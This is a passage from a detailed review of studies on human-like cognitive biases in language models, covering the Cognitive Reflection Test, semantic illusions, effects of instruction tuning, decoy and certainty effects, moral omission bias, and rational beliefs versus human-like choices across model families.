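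| GPT-4 | 95 | 0 | 5 | 88 | 10 | 2 |

The earliest models mostly failed to understand the questions. When asked how long a colony of bats would take to fill half the cave, GPT-1 said "a lot" and GPT-2 said the colony would take 60 days to double in size. Babbage and curie got 15 percent of the CRT problems right, but almost entirely by accident. All but one of their correct answers were to widget problems, where repeating the most frequent number gives the right answer. In the jacket problem, for example, the answer is 7, which appears three times, while 4 appears only twice. So the fall from 15 percent correct in curie to 3 percent in text-davinci-001 doesn't mean the larger model had lost a skill.

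The davinci models understood the CRT problems well enough to be misled by them, giving the tempting answer to between 70 and 90 percent, compared with 55 percent for people. The clearest evidence that size mattered is the rise from 21 percent for curie to 70 percent for text-davinci-001, because these two models differed mainly in size. On the illusions, tempting answers were already common in smaller models, perhaps because those questions need no arithmetic.

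Hagendorff and colleagues think the davinci models were not simply bad at math, because the tempting wrong answers often need a calculation too. For example, a model has to halve 60 to answer 30 days. The illusions need no calculation, and text-davinci-003 fell for 72 percent of them, while people fell for 64 percent.

Answering an illusion as if it made sense is a human-like error only if the model knows the relevant fact. One question asked who designed la Sagrada Família, "located in Madrid". If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers cleared the conversation and asked where the church is. If the model did not know it was in Barcelona, they moved its original answer to the atypical category. This check is sensible but weak for some questions. For example, a model can guess the right answer to the follow-up question "Do whales have gills?" The paper describes the check only for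 models, so some of the people who gave tempting answers may not have known the facts.

The pattern reversed with ChatGPT. ChatGPT-3.5 got 59 percent of the CRT problems right and GPT-4 about 95 percent, both well above people, and GPT-4 did not give the tempting answer to any of the 150. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 no longer made these errors. The evidence that the biases disappeared is weaker elsewhere. ChatGPT-3.5 still accepted the false assumption in 24 percent of the illusions and GPT-4 in 10 percent, and ChatGPT-3.5's CRT accuracy varied widely across the three types of problem.

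### Asking for reasoning, and forbidding it

The ChatGPT models also gave longer answers. About 97 percent of ChatGPT-3.5's answers to the CRT problems and 85 percent of GPT-4's contained some chain of thought, while text-davinci-003 wrote only brief answers. The prompts may explain part of this difference. For the older models, the researchers put "Question:" before each problem and "Answer:" after it, a format that encourages short replies. The ChatGPT models received the problem without these labels, along with OpenAI's default instruction to be a helpful assistant.

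To test whether the written steps mattered, the researchers first added the sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the prompts for text-davinci-003. The model then wrote out steps every time. Its correct answers rose from 5 to 28 percent and its tempting answers fell from 80 to 29 percent, so its tendency to give the tempting answer could be changed. But atypical answers rose from 15 to 43 percent. Other errors replaced more than half of the tempting ones that the model now avoided, usually because it used the wrong method or carried out its method badly.

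The added sentence also names a method, algebra, which suits some of the problems better than others. Correct answers rose from 0 to 42 percent on the bat-and-ball problems, where the solution is a short equation, but only from 12 to 16 percent on the lily-pad problems. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a hint as well as that of reasoning in steps.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers told ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without explaining their reasoning. Both complied and wrote no steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each type of problem.

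| | Bat and ball | Widgets | Lily pads |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35 | 31 | 48 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 100 | 24 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, reasoning forbidden | 80 | 28 | 88 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| GPT-4, reasoning forbidden | 84 | 80 | 100 |

Without written reasoning, GPT-4's overall accuracy fell from 95 to 88 percent, and its tempting answers rose from none to 10 percent. Written reasoning helped GPT-4 a little but can't explain most of its advantage over text-davinci-003, which also answered without steps and got 5 percent right. This is the most important result in the study because, if ChatGPT and GPT-4 had avoided the errors only by writing out their reasoning, forbidding it should have brought the errors back.

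Hagendorff and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy for ChatGPT-3.5. That is true on average, but its accuracy fell 20 points on the bat-and-ball problems and rose 32 points on the lily-pad problems. When it was free to reason about the lily-pad problems, it never gave the tempting answer, but it got 44 percent of them wrong in other ways. It may have attempted a calculation with exponents and made a mistake, whereas a short answer only required subtracting one day from the total.

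The widget problems are the clearest exception to the claim that the errors vanished with ChatGPT. ChatGPT-3.5 got fewer of them right than people did, and gave the tempting answer to 44 percent. In most of those cases it wrote out steps first. The researchers argue that a tempting answer from the older models must come from a fast process like System 1, because those models could not deliberate. The widget results show that a model can also reach the tempting answer through a chain of thought, so the answer alone is not enough to tell how a model arrived at it.

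### Two examples are enough

If ChatGPT could solve the problems without writing out steps, it might have learned to do so from similar problems. People who have seen a puzzle before may also solve it quickly, although psychologists disagree about how much this affects CRT scores. To test whether seeing similar problems could help a language model in this way, the researchers went back to text-davinci-003 and showed it up to 49 other problems of the same type, with correct answers, before each problem it had to solve.

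On the widget problems, accuracy rose from 2 to 92 percent after two examples. On the lily-pad problems, it rose from 12 to 92 percent after seven. The bat-and-ball problems were the hardest to learn, with accuracy rising from 0 to 78 percent after 30 examples. Nobody had retrained the model, so text-davinci-003 must already have been able to produce the right answers without written steps, given a suitable prompt.

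What it learned may have been quite shallow. Each type of problem has a simple recipe:

- Widgets: repeat the time stated in the problem.
- Lily pads: subtract one from the total time.
- Bat and ball: subtract the price difference from the total, then halve the result.

The model needed the fewest examples for the simplest recipe and the most for the most complicated, as one would expect if it was learning recipes. Hagendorff and colleagues themselves point out the recipes. All 50 lily-pad problems ask about half of something that doubles, so a model could get every one right without understanding doubling. A model relying on the recipe would fail if asked when the lake was a quarter covered, which is two days before the end. The study didn't include such questions, which would have distinguished a recipe from an understanding of growth.

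The researchers ran similar tests with the illusions, which are too varied for a single method to solve. When they told text-davinci-003 to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions, its correct answers rose from 18 to 54 percent. With ten or more solved examples, they rose to over 64 percent. The model therefore had much of the knowledge it needed but normally did not use it. However, the instruction strongly hints that the questions contain false assumptions, and every example contained one. Including ordinary questions would have shown whether the model had become better at finding false assumptions or just more likely to object to any question.

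### How the study changed between versions

The three researchers posted their first version, *Machine intuition*, in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. It described human-like errors in GPT-3.5 and included no results for ChatGPT. They later added the newer models and retitled the paper *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*. They had therefore set out to document the errors, which makes their later finding that the errors disappeared in newer models more credible.

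Hagendorff and Fabi reported a wider set of tests, using an earlier set of problems, in a June 2023 preprint, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*. They withdrew it in August because it overlapped with the three-author study, which *Nature Computational Science* published in October. The published paper is the better source for the main figures because it used newer problems and included human participants.

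The two sets of results mostly agree. In both, text-davinci-003 got about 5 percent of the CRT problems right and GPT-4 nearly all of them. The exception is ChatGPT-3.5, which got 78 percent right in June but 59 percent in the published paper. Its scores on the bat-and-ball problems (100 percent) and the lily pad problems (56 percent) were the same in both, so the whole gap comes from the widget problems, where it scored 78 percent in June and 24 percent in the paper.

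The widget problems had changed between the two tests. In a typical early problem, 4 people sew 4 jackets in 4 hours, and the question, which comes last as in Frederick's original, is how long 8 people would need for 8 jackets. In the later problems, the question comes first and is usually about a smaller group than the one in the example. The researchers did not test these changes one at a time, and OpenAI may have updated ChatGPT in the meantime, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. Still, a score that falls by 54 points when the wording changes is weak evidence that ChatGPT-3.5 had mastered this type of problem. The June title described the errors as disappearing in GPT-4, but the published title describes them as disappearing in ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT's score had just dropped.

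Hagendorff and Fabi also tested simplified versions of the problems. They deleted the phrase "more than" from the bat-and-ball problems, so that in one, a rice cooker and a food processor together cost $200 and the food processor costs $40, which leaves $160 for the rice cooker. They simplified the other types in a similar way, and text-davinci-003 got 95 percent of the simplified problems right, so it could do simple arithmetic. In the examples they give, the right answer to the simplified problem is also the tempting wrong answer to the original. The model seems to have answered the easier question in both cases, much as Tversky and Kahneman described people replacing a hard judgment with an easier one.

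Some of the figures for GPT-4 conflict. The published paper gives its CRT accuracy as 96 percent in one place and 95 in another, and the results by type add up to 143 of 150, or 95 percent. The paper also says that GPT-4 solved 24 percent of the problems without writing steps. That is impossible if about 85 percent of its answers contained steps, and the results by type give 16 percent. *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (Reese, 2023), a Stanford business school article based on an interview with Kosinski, puts GPT-4's accuracy with chain of thought at nearly 80 percent. This is probably the share of *all* the problems that GPT-4 solved correctly by reasoning in writing, which is 79 percent. Adding the 16 percent that it solved without steps gives the paper's 95 percent.

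### Size, feedback or practice

Written reasoning accounts for only part of the change. The other possible causes are larger models, training on human feedback, and exposure to similar puzzles. The researchers say they can only speculate about these, because OpenAI discloses little about how it trains its models.

They think size alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. According to OpenAI, the model behind ChatGPT-3.5 came from fine-tuning text-davinci-003 for chat, so the two are probably about equally large. Yet accuracy on the CRT problems rose from 5 percent with text-davinci-003 to 59 percent with ChatGPT-3.5. This is a good argument about ChatGPT-3.5, but it does not cover GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published. A larger network may well have contributed to GPT-4's further rise to 95 percent.

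Results from other developers' models suggest that size does not fully explain the earlier growth in tempting answers either. In Hagendorff and Fabi's tests, the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, gave the tempting answer to 88 percent of the bat-and-ball problems, while BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion, did so on 52 percent. OPT, an older Meta model almost the same size as this LLaMA, gave the tempting answer to only 8 percent and mostly gave atypical answers. How well a model understands the question seems to matter more than its number of parameters, and the two happened to rise together among OpenAI's GPT-3 models.

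The second candidate is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hagendorff and colleagues write that OpenAI had used it since text-davinci-002. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, says text-davinci-003 was the first of the two models trained with it. Either way, text-davinci-003 had this training and still gave the tempting wrong answer to 80 percent of the CRT problems, so the technique alone did not remove the errors. If Scale AI is right, comparing the two models suggests its effect was small. Correct answers rose from 3 to 5 percent on the CRT problems and from 8 to 18 percent on the illusions.

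The researchers suggest that a change in the training procedure may have mattered more. For ChatGPT, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. If the trainers wrote out their working or politely corrected a user's mistakes, the model would learn to do the same. That could explain the longer answers and the better results on the illusions, but the researchers cannot test this without access to the training data.

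The remaining explanation is practice. ChatGPT's training probably included many puzzles like those in the CRT, and the experiment with text-davinci-003 shows that a model may need only a few examples. ChatGPT-3.5's results fit this explanation fairly well, since it solved every bat-and-ball problem, the most famous type, but did much worse on widget problems that departed from their usual order. The researchers consider practice a less likely explanation for the illusions, because the false assumptions have so little in common. Practice may therefore have removed the CRT errors, while training for conversation may have taught the models to question false assumptions.

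### What disappeared

The researchers question whether to call these answers errors. Some psychologists argue for judging a way of thinking by how well it suits its usual environment, a standard they call ecological rationality. The CRT and the illusions are a "hostile" environment, designed to mislead. In ordinary conversation, people often overlook small slips, and someone who checked every word would be tiresome to talk to. Hagendorff and Fabi add that such checking could disrupt the rapid turn-taking that conversation depends on.

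This is a better defense of the errors on illusions than of those on the CRT. A listener who hears "Moses" and understands "Noah" has probably grasped what the speaker meant, but no interpretation of the coffee table problem makes 20 cents correct. Even for the illusions, the defense is weaker for a language model than for a friend in conversation, since many people use these models to look up facts. Someone who asks which Pakistani city the Taj Mahal is in needs to be told that it is in India. The researchers also mention the downside of leaving such mistakes uncorrected.

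Even by the usual standard, the results cover only two kinds of problem. Many of the biases that Tversky and Kahneman studied also involve problems with a correct answer, and GPT-4 did not avoid all of them. *ChatGPT Challenges the Case for Human Irrationality*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the conjunction fallacy, overconfidence and the gambler's fallacy (the belief that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads) among the errors that GPT-4 still readily made. The essay uses this to question whether such errors prove people irrational.

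More recent chat models have a similarly mixed record. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, published in June 2026, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On Wason's card task, the models were significantly more accurate than people in every case except ChatGPT in Russian. But when they estimated how often words occur, they showed signs of the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

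A model that makes fewer human-like errors can make other errors instead. On the CRT, 26 percent of ChatGPT-3.5's answers were atypical and 15 percent were the tempting ones, so its results are not convincing when judged by correct answers, though GPT-4's are. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, a separate study that also distinguished human-like mistakes from others, found that most of the models' wrong answers did not come from a human bias. GPT-3.5 had the highest share of human-like wrong answers, at 21.7 percent of its responses.

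The study's largest gap is that it included no framing, anchoring or gamble tasks, so it provides no evidence about inconsistent choices. Hagendorff and colleagues note that in people the CRT predicts unbiased decision-making more generally. Concluding that GPT-4 had also lost its framing effects would require assuming that the same link holds in language models. A model that learned the puzzles from examples could solve all of them and still choose as inconsistently as before.

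Early tests of choices give reason to doubt the link. *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* used the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. Like the sure 3,000 and its scaled-down version, the pair tests the independence axiom. GPT violated the axiom, but in the opposite direction from people. Bini and colleagues later found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to preference questions, the reverse of the trend on the bat-and-ball problem.

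## The case that instruction tuning adds biases

Hagendorff and colleagues had no results for the davinci base model, and none of their tasks involved choosing between gambles or goods. Itzhak and colleagues covered both in *Instructed to Bias*. They compared base models with their tuned versions and found that tuning mostly strengthened human-like biases. This at first seems to contradict the finding that such biases disappeared in ChatGPT, which is itself heavily tuned.

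### Phones and diamonds

Itzhak and colleagues tested the certainty effect (the special appeal of a sure 3,000) along with two biases that the GPT-3 studies had not covered. One was the decoy effect, in which adding an option that nobody should want changes the choice between the other two. In their example, one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. The second version of the question adds a third phone, which also has a rating of 60 but costs $438. This phone is plainly worse than the $350 one, but not plainly worse than the $130 one, which has lower quality. In people, such a decoy tends to draw choices toward the option that beats it, here the $350 phone.

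Someone who prefers the $130 phone to the $350 one has no reason to switch to the $350 one when offered a third phone they don't want. No fixed ranking of the phones can produce the switch. The decoy effect is therefore better evidence of incoherence than the certainty effect, which violates only the disputed independence axiom.

The other new bias is belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. For example, one argument says that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the transparent gems might all be other stones, but people tend to accept the argument because the conclusion is true in real life. The control version has the same form with invented words: all zint are thade, some thade are snaff things, so some zint are snaff things.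 Unlike the decoy and certainty effects, belief bias concerns a question with a correct answer.

The bias score is again the share of treatment prompts on which a model picks the target option minus the same share for control prompts. In the phone example, the target is the $350 phone, the control has two phones, and the treatment has three. The researchers varied the prices, the wording and the order of the options, and ran the decoy test on frying pans, phones, cars and real estate, with more than 1,100 treatment prompts for each.

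### Before and after tuning

Besides OpenAI's models, the researchers tested two open base models, Mistral 7B and Google's T5, and an instruction-tuned version of each. The decoy test has two scores because the target can be the more expensive or the cheaper option. The belief bias test also has two, one for valid arguments and one for invalid ones.

| Model | Certainty | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheaper target |
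|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

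On certainty and belief, every tuned model scored higher than its base model, and most of the differences were statistically significant, though T5's small rise on certainty was not. Text-davinci-003's score of 0.67 is very large. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 version of the problem, 78 percent of people chose the sure amount and 42 percent chose the matching option when both options were risky, which would be a score of 0.36.

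The decoy results are much less consistent. Flan-T5 scored 0.20 with a cheaper target and −0.18 with an expensive one. In the control, it already chose the more expensive product almost every time, so a decoy could hardly make that product more popular. When the researchers added an even more expensive decoy, the model sometimes chose the decoy itself, which produced the negative score. That is a worse mistake than the decoy effect, since the decoy has no advantages, but on this scale it counts as the opposite of a human bias.

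GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, so the researchers compared it with text-davinci-003 using one-shot prompts, which begin with one example question and answer. For the choice tasks, the example was an arbitrary choice, such as between a white shirt and a black one.

| One-shot score | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Belief, valid | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Belief, invalid | 0.47 | 0.41 |
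| Decoy, expensive target | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Decoy, cheaper target | 0.03 | 0.05 |

GPT-4 showed less than half the certainty effect of its predecessor, text-davinci-003, and slightly less belief bias. It also showed a large decoy effect, which text-davinci-003 did not, but only when the target was the expensive option. These differences are not evidence about tuning, because the researchers had no access to GPT-4's base model for comparison.

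### What a low score can hide

The argument that tuning adds bias depends on the base models having little bias to begin with. Davinci's scores do not establish that. Itzhak and colleagues report that in the decoy tests it chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. They used every possible order, so with two options the target comes last in half of the prompts, and with three options in a third of them. A model that always picks the last option therefore scores

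1/3 − 1/2 ≈ −0.17,

and davinci scored −0.15 and −0.17. A model choosing at random would also average −0.17. A model with a fixed ranking of the products would score zero, because it would ignore the decoy.

Of the three OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 had the decoy scores closest to zero, at −0.02 and 0.08, so its choices were more like a consistent shopper's than davinci's were. Its scores were also the highest of the three, but that doesn't mean it was more biased. Tuning seems to have replaced choosing by position with something closer to a preference.

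The same problem may affect the other tests. The certainty test offers two options in both versions, so a model that always picks the last one would score 0.00, as davinci did. The researchers mention davinci's tendency to pick the last option only for the decoys, so it is unknown whether davinci also did so here. On the syllogisms, a model that called every argument valid would also score zero. Among OpenAI's GPT-3 models, bias scores rose with accuracy on the syllogisms, and davinci had the lowest of both. Hagendorff and colleagues similarly found that the smallest models avoided the tempting answers mainly because they did not understand the question.

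Base Mistral is better evidence for the researchers' claim. Its decoy scores of 0.03 and −0.05 are far from −0.17, so it was not simply choosing by position.

The researchers also obtained answers from the two kinds of model differently. Tuned models wrote out their choice, whereas the researchers inferred base models' choices from answer probabilities. They corrected these probabilities for answers that a model favored regardless of the question, by comparing each answer's probability after the full prompt with its probability after the word "Answer:" alone. They tried the same correction on the tuned models in a small check and got similar results, so the method of reading the answers probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

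A base model may still not recognize that it is supposed to make a choice, so the researchers put a few examples about shirts before each question to show the format. The scores of davinci and T5 stayed low, which supports the researchers' view that instruction tuning adds biases. But base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct scored without examples. Mistral had evidently learned the bias, or most of what it needed for it, before any instruction tuning. Tuning may have done little more than teach it to answer in the right format, which a few examples can also do.

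The comparison between OpenAI's models has further weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that davinci and text-davinci-002 differ in more than tuning, and they rely on T5 and Mistral for the claim that instruction tuning alone can produce biases. Their only evidence on human feedback is the comparison of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, in which the certainty score rose from 0.24 to 0.67. They attribute this rise to RLHF in their results, but write in their limitations that they cannot determine whether RLHF alone was responsible, because OpenAI has not published its training procedures.

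The paper treats the option with the highest expected value as the rational choice. This distorts its scores little, but it does affect how the results are described. The paper says that people in the control "tend to choose rationally", which implies that only the choice of the sure 3,000 needs explaining, when the inconsistency is between that choice and the one people make in the control.

The belief scores are harder to interpret. The paper defines them as comparing arguments in which belief and logic agree with arguments about invented things, so a positive score means that familiar content helped the model get the right answer. Words like "diamonds" might be easier for a model to handle than "zint" for reasons unrelated to belief. Elsewhere the researchers describe the same scores as losses of accuracy, which would fit the diamond example better. On either reading, a high score means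 that the answers depended on what the argument was about, when only its form should matter.

### Training the same models again

The 2023 study had one tuned model for each comparison, so it couldn't separate the effect of the instruction data from that of the base model or chance. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate them by tuning T5 and OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and measuring 32 biases. Thirty came from a benchmark of management scenarios by Malberg and colleagues. In its anchoring test, for example, a manager decides what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol, and one version first asks whether the share will be more than 74 percent. The other two biases were the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments.

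OLMo's results already complicated the earlier finding. Its developers' own tuning raised its score for belief bias on invalid arguments from 0.00 to 0.53, much as in the other models, but lowered its score on valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32 and its certainty score from 0.00 to −0.13. The researchers describe these two drops as decreases in bias. Human-like bias did decrease, but both scores ended further from zero. On valid arguments, the tuned model's answers depended more on irrelevant content than before, in the opposite direction from people's.

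Their first experiment measured chance. They tuned each model three times on the same data and changed only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the parameters that tuning adds. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly moved, but some biases changed a great deal. These are the scores of OLMo after three rounds of training on Tulu-2, the conversational dataset its developers had used:

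| | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| Status quo bias | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The same tuning recipe, run with three different seeds, produced one model with a certainty effect, one with almost none, and one with the reverse effect. T5's rise from 0.09 to 0.17 in the 2023 study could easily be this kind of noise. Mistral's rise from 0.03 to 0.29 is harder to attribute to noise, and text-davinci-003's score of 0.67 is far above 0.25, the highest certainty score in any of the repeated runs. Still, a single tuned model is weak evidence about a tuning method. Averages over the three seeds were more stable, but they correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' original models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

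In the second experiment, called cross-tuning, the researchers swapped the instruction data, training OLMo on Flan, the collection of language tasks used for Flan-T5, and T5 on Tulu-2. With three seeds for each combination of base model and data, this gave twelve models. If biases come from the instruction data, models tuned on the same data should have similar biases even when their base models differ. If biases come from pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, models with the same base should resemble each other regardless of the tuning data.

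The researchers represented each model by a list of its 32 scores and measured the distances between the lists. Models with the same base were about 11 percent closer to each other than to models with the other base, compared with only about 4 percent for models with the same instruction data. For belief bias on valid arguments, all six models built on OLMo had negative scores and all six built on T5 had positive ones, whichever instruction dataset was used.

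They repeated the analysis on six versions of Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 2 that other groups had tuned, and these too were more alike when they shared a base model. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so their differences might not come from the text they learned from, but Llama 2 and Mistral are much more alike in size and architecture.

The title suggests a firmer conclusion than these numbers support. The base model clearly matters: when a program sorted the models into two groups by their scores on individual scenarios, the groups matched the two base models with only two exceptions. But an 11 percent difference in distance is modest, and the cross-tuning analysis compares tuned models only with one another. It can explain why tuned models differ in their biases, but not why they have more bias than base models, which was the 2023 finding. Itzhak and colleagues suppose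 that pretraining leaves a "latent" bias that becomes visible only after tuning, though they do not measure it directly. The rise in base Mistral's certainty score after a few examples is a reason to believe in latent bias. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* also reports preliminary evidence that models without fine-tuning or human feedback have another choice bias, favoring options with a higher relative reward, sometimes at the expense of the absolute reward.

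So the 2023 claim that tuning *introduces* biases is too strong. Tuning often makes a model's answers depend more on irrelevant details, but the base model has more influence than the instruction data on which details affect the answers and in which direction. These findings cover only instruction tuning. None of the cross-tuned models had RLHF, so the follow-up does not explain the jump between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

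### Answering no to both questions

More direct evidence that tuning adds biases comes from moral choices. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave realistic dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning they usually recommended doing nothing over taking action. The models included GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the tuned version of Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

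Further experiments changed the wording of the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The question can be whether the person should leave the call to help, or whether they should stay on the call rather than help. Answering no to both is a contradiction, but the models often leaned toward no with either wording. In dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers to judge their behavior, the wording changed answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

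This is a framing effect in the strict sense, because the two questions describe the same choice. People are fairly consistent across the two wordings. A model's advice could match people's on most dilemmas and still reverse when the same dilemma is worded differently.

To find the source, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for chat had both biases. The base model had neither, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Including Centaur makes the comparison more convincing, because a base model may lack a bias only because the question has little effect on its answers, as with davinci and the decoys. Centaur was trained further on people's choices and still lacked both biases, which suggests that something specific to chat tuning produces them. However, the comparison covers only one family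 of models, and developers tune their chat models in different ways.

Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot. This is plausible for omission bias, since raters may see a cautious answer as more responsible. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a related route, in which the reward model learns the raters' biases and passes them on, sometimes amplified. This route could not easily produce the bias toward answering "no", because people hardly have that bias. More likely, raters approved of cautious answers that happened to say "no", and the model learned to favor the word as well as the caution. Nobody has tested this explanation on the training data.

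### Where the two findings conflict

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) calls the findings of Hagendorff and Itzhak complementary. This is mostly right for OpenAI's models, because the two studies compared different pairs of models. Itzhak and colleagues found that bias rose between davinci and text-davinci-003, and Hagendorff and colleagues found that errors fell between text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. Text-davinci-003 had the higher score in both comparisons, so human-like bias could have risen with the early tuned models and fallen with the later ones. The drop in GPT-4's certainty score, from 0.43 to 0.20, fits that pattern.

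The studies also tested different things. GPT-4 learned that the ball costs 5 cents and still preferred the $350 phone when a worse one appeared beside it. These results don't conflict, because solving the ball puzzle doesn't require stable preferences between phones.

They do conflict over belief bias. Like the bat-and-ball problem, a syllogism has a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so if GPT-4 had generally stopped falling for tempting answers, its belief bias should have nearly vanished too. It got 84 percent of the syllogisms right, more than any earlier GPT model, but its score on invalid arguments was still 0.41. GPT-4 probably answered without written reasoning, because the example in the prompt had a one-word answer. The lack of written reasoning cannot fully explain the bias, though, because GPT-4 solved 88 percent of the CRT problems when the researchers forbade it to reason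 in writing. The errors vanished only on a few kinds of puzzle, so the claim that they disappeared does not extend even to all questions with correct answers.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of human feedback. Hagendorff and colleagues list it among the possible reasons for ChatGPT's improvement, whereas Itzhak and colleagues attribute the stronger biases of text-davinci-003 to it. Neither group could test its suggestion, because only OpenAI could have trained the same model with and without human feedback.

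There is clearer evidence that human-like errors can occur without instruction tuning. In the tests by Hagendorff and Fabi, the base models BLOOM and LLaMA gave the tempting wrong answer to 56 and 63 percent of the questions. Davinci, which was trained only to predict human text, scored almost zero for the certainty effect and belief bias in the tests by Itzhak and colleagues. But when Nye and colleagues tested it on the bat-and-ball problem in 2021, it gave the tempting wrong answer that the ball costs 10 cents.

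## The case that beliefs became more rational and choices more human-like

The human-like errors that GPT-4 stopped making were mainly on puzzles with correct answers, while instruction tuning strengthened some biases in choices. Both findings would make sense if beliefs and choices moved in opposite directions as models improved. Bini and colleagues make the fullest case for this in a working paper dated January 2026. They gave sixteen classic questions to twelve models and found that newer and larger models held more rational beliefs but made more human-like choices.

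### Sixteen questions, twelve models

The models came from the OpenAI GPT, Anthropic Claude, Google Gemini and Meta Llama families. The researchers chose three from each family: a large recent model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. All twelve came out between 2022 and 2024, so "newer" here means newer than models such as GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

The ten belief questions include the two hospitals, Linda, Wason's cards and the wheel of fortune. The six preference questions include the pair in which someone starts with either $1,000 or $2,000 and faces the same final amounts. Each model answered each question 100 times. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (matching the usual human departure from rationality) or other.

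The clearest examples come from Gemini and Claude. On the belief questions, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly correct answers to two of the ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. On the preference questions, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Across all the families, the average changes in percentage points were:

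| | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model instead of older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger model instead of smaller | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the 22-point rise in human-like choices among larger models. Larger models therefore gave fewer answers that the researchers counted as rational, but it is not clear that they gave human-like answers more often.

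The comparison by size is also weaker for the GPT-4 models than for the Llama 3 models. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4 but give no parameter count for it. GPT-4o also came out a year later and scored higher on a broad test of knowledge. The two Llama 3 models share a similar design and training data and differ mainly in size.

### Six questions about preferences

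The averages hide a lot of variation. This table gives the percentage of human-like answers from the four large recent models.

| Preference question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same final amounts, described as gains or losses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| $5 for sure, or a 0.1% chance of $5,000; then the same with losses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
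| Driving five minutes to save $5 on a cheap or an expensive item | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| $100 today or $110 tomorrow; then both a month later | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Betting on an urn with known or unknown contents | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first row is the framing pair. Bini and colleagues put both versions in one prompt and told the model to treat them as separate. Every time, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure $500 gain and then, in the same reply, gambled to avoid the sure $500 loss. In GPT-3, Binz and Schulz had found a shift of only 10 points on this pair. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both versions every time, so not every capable model reverses its choice.

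Most entries in the table are 0 or 100, so the hundred repetitions add little to the first answer. Each model in effect provides six observations, each from one wording of one famous question. The researchers' significance tests adjust for similarity among answers to the same question, but such corrections are unreliable with only six questions.

Two of the six are also poor tests of consistency. Turning down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 is a single choice, and a cautious enough person can make it without contradicting expected utility theory, although that much caution would look extreme in larger bets.

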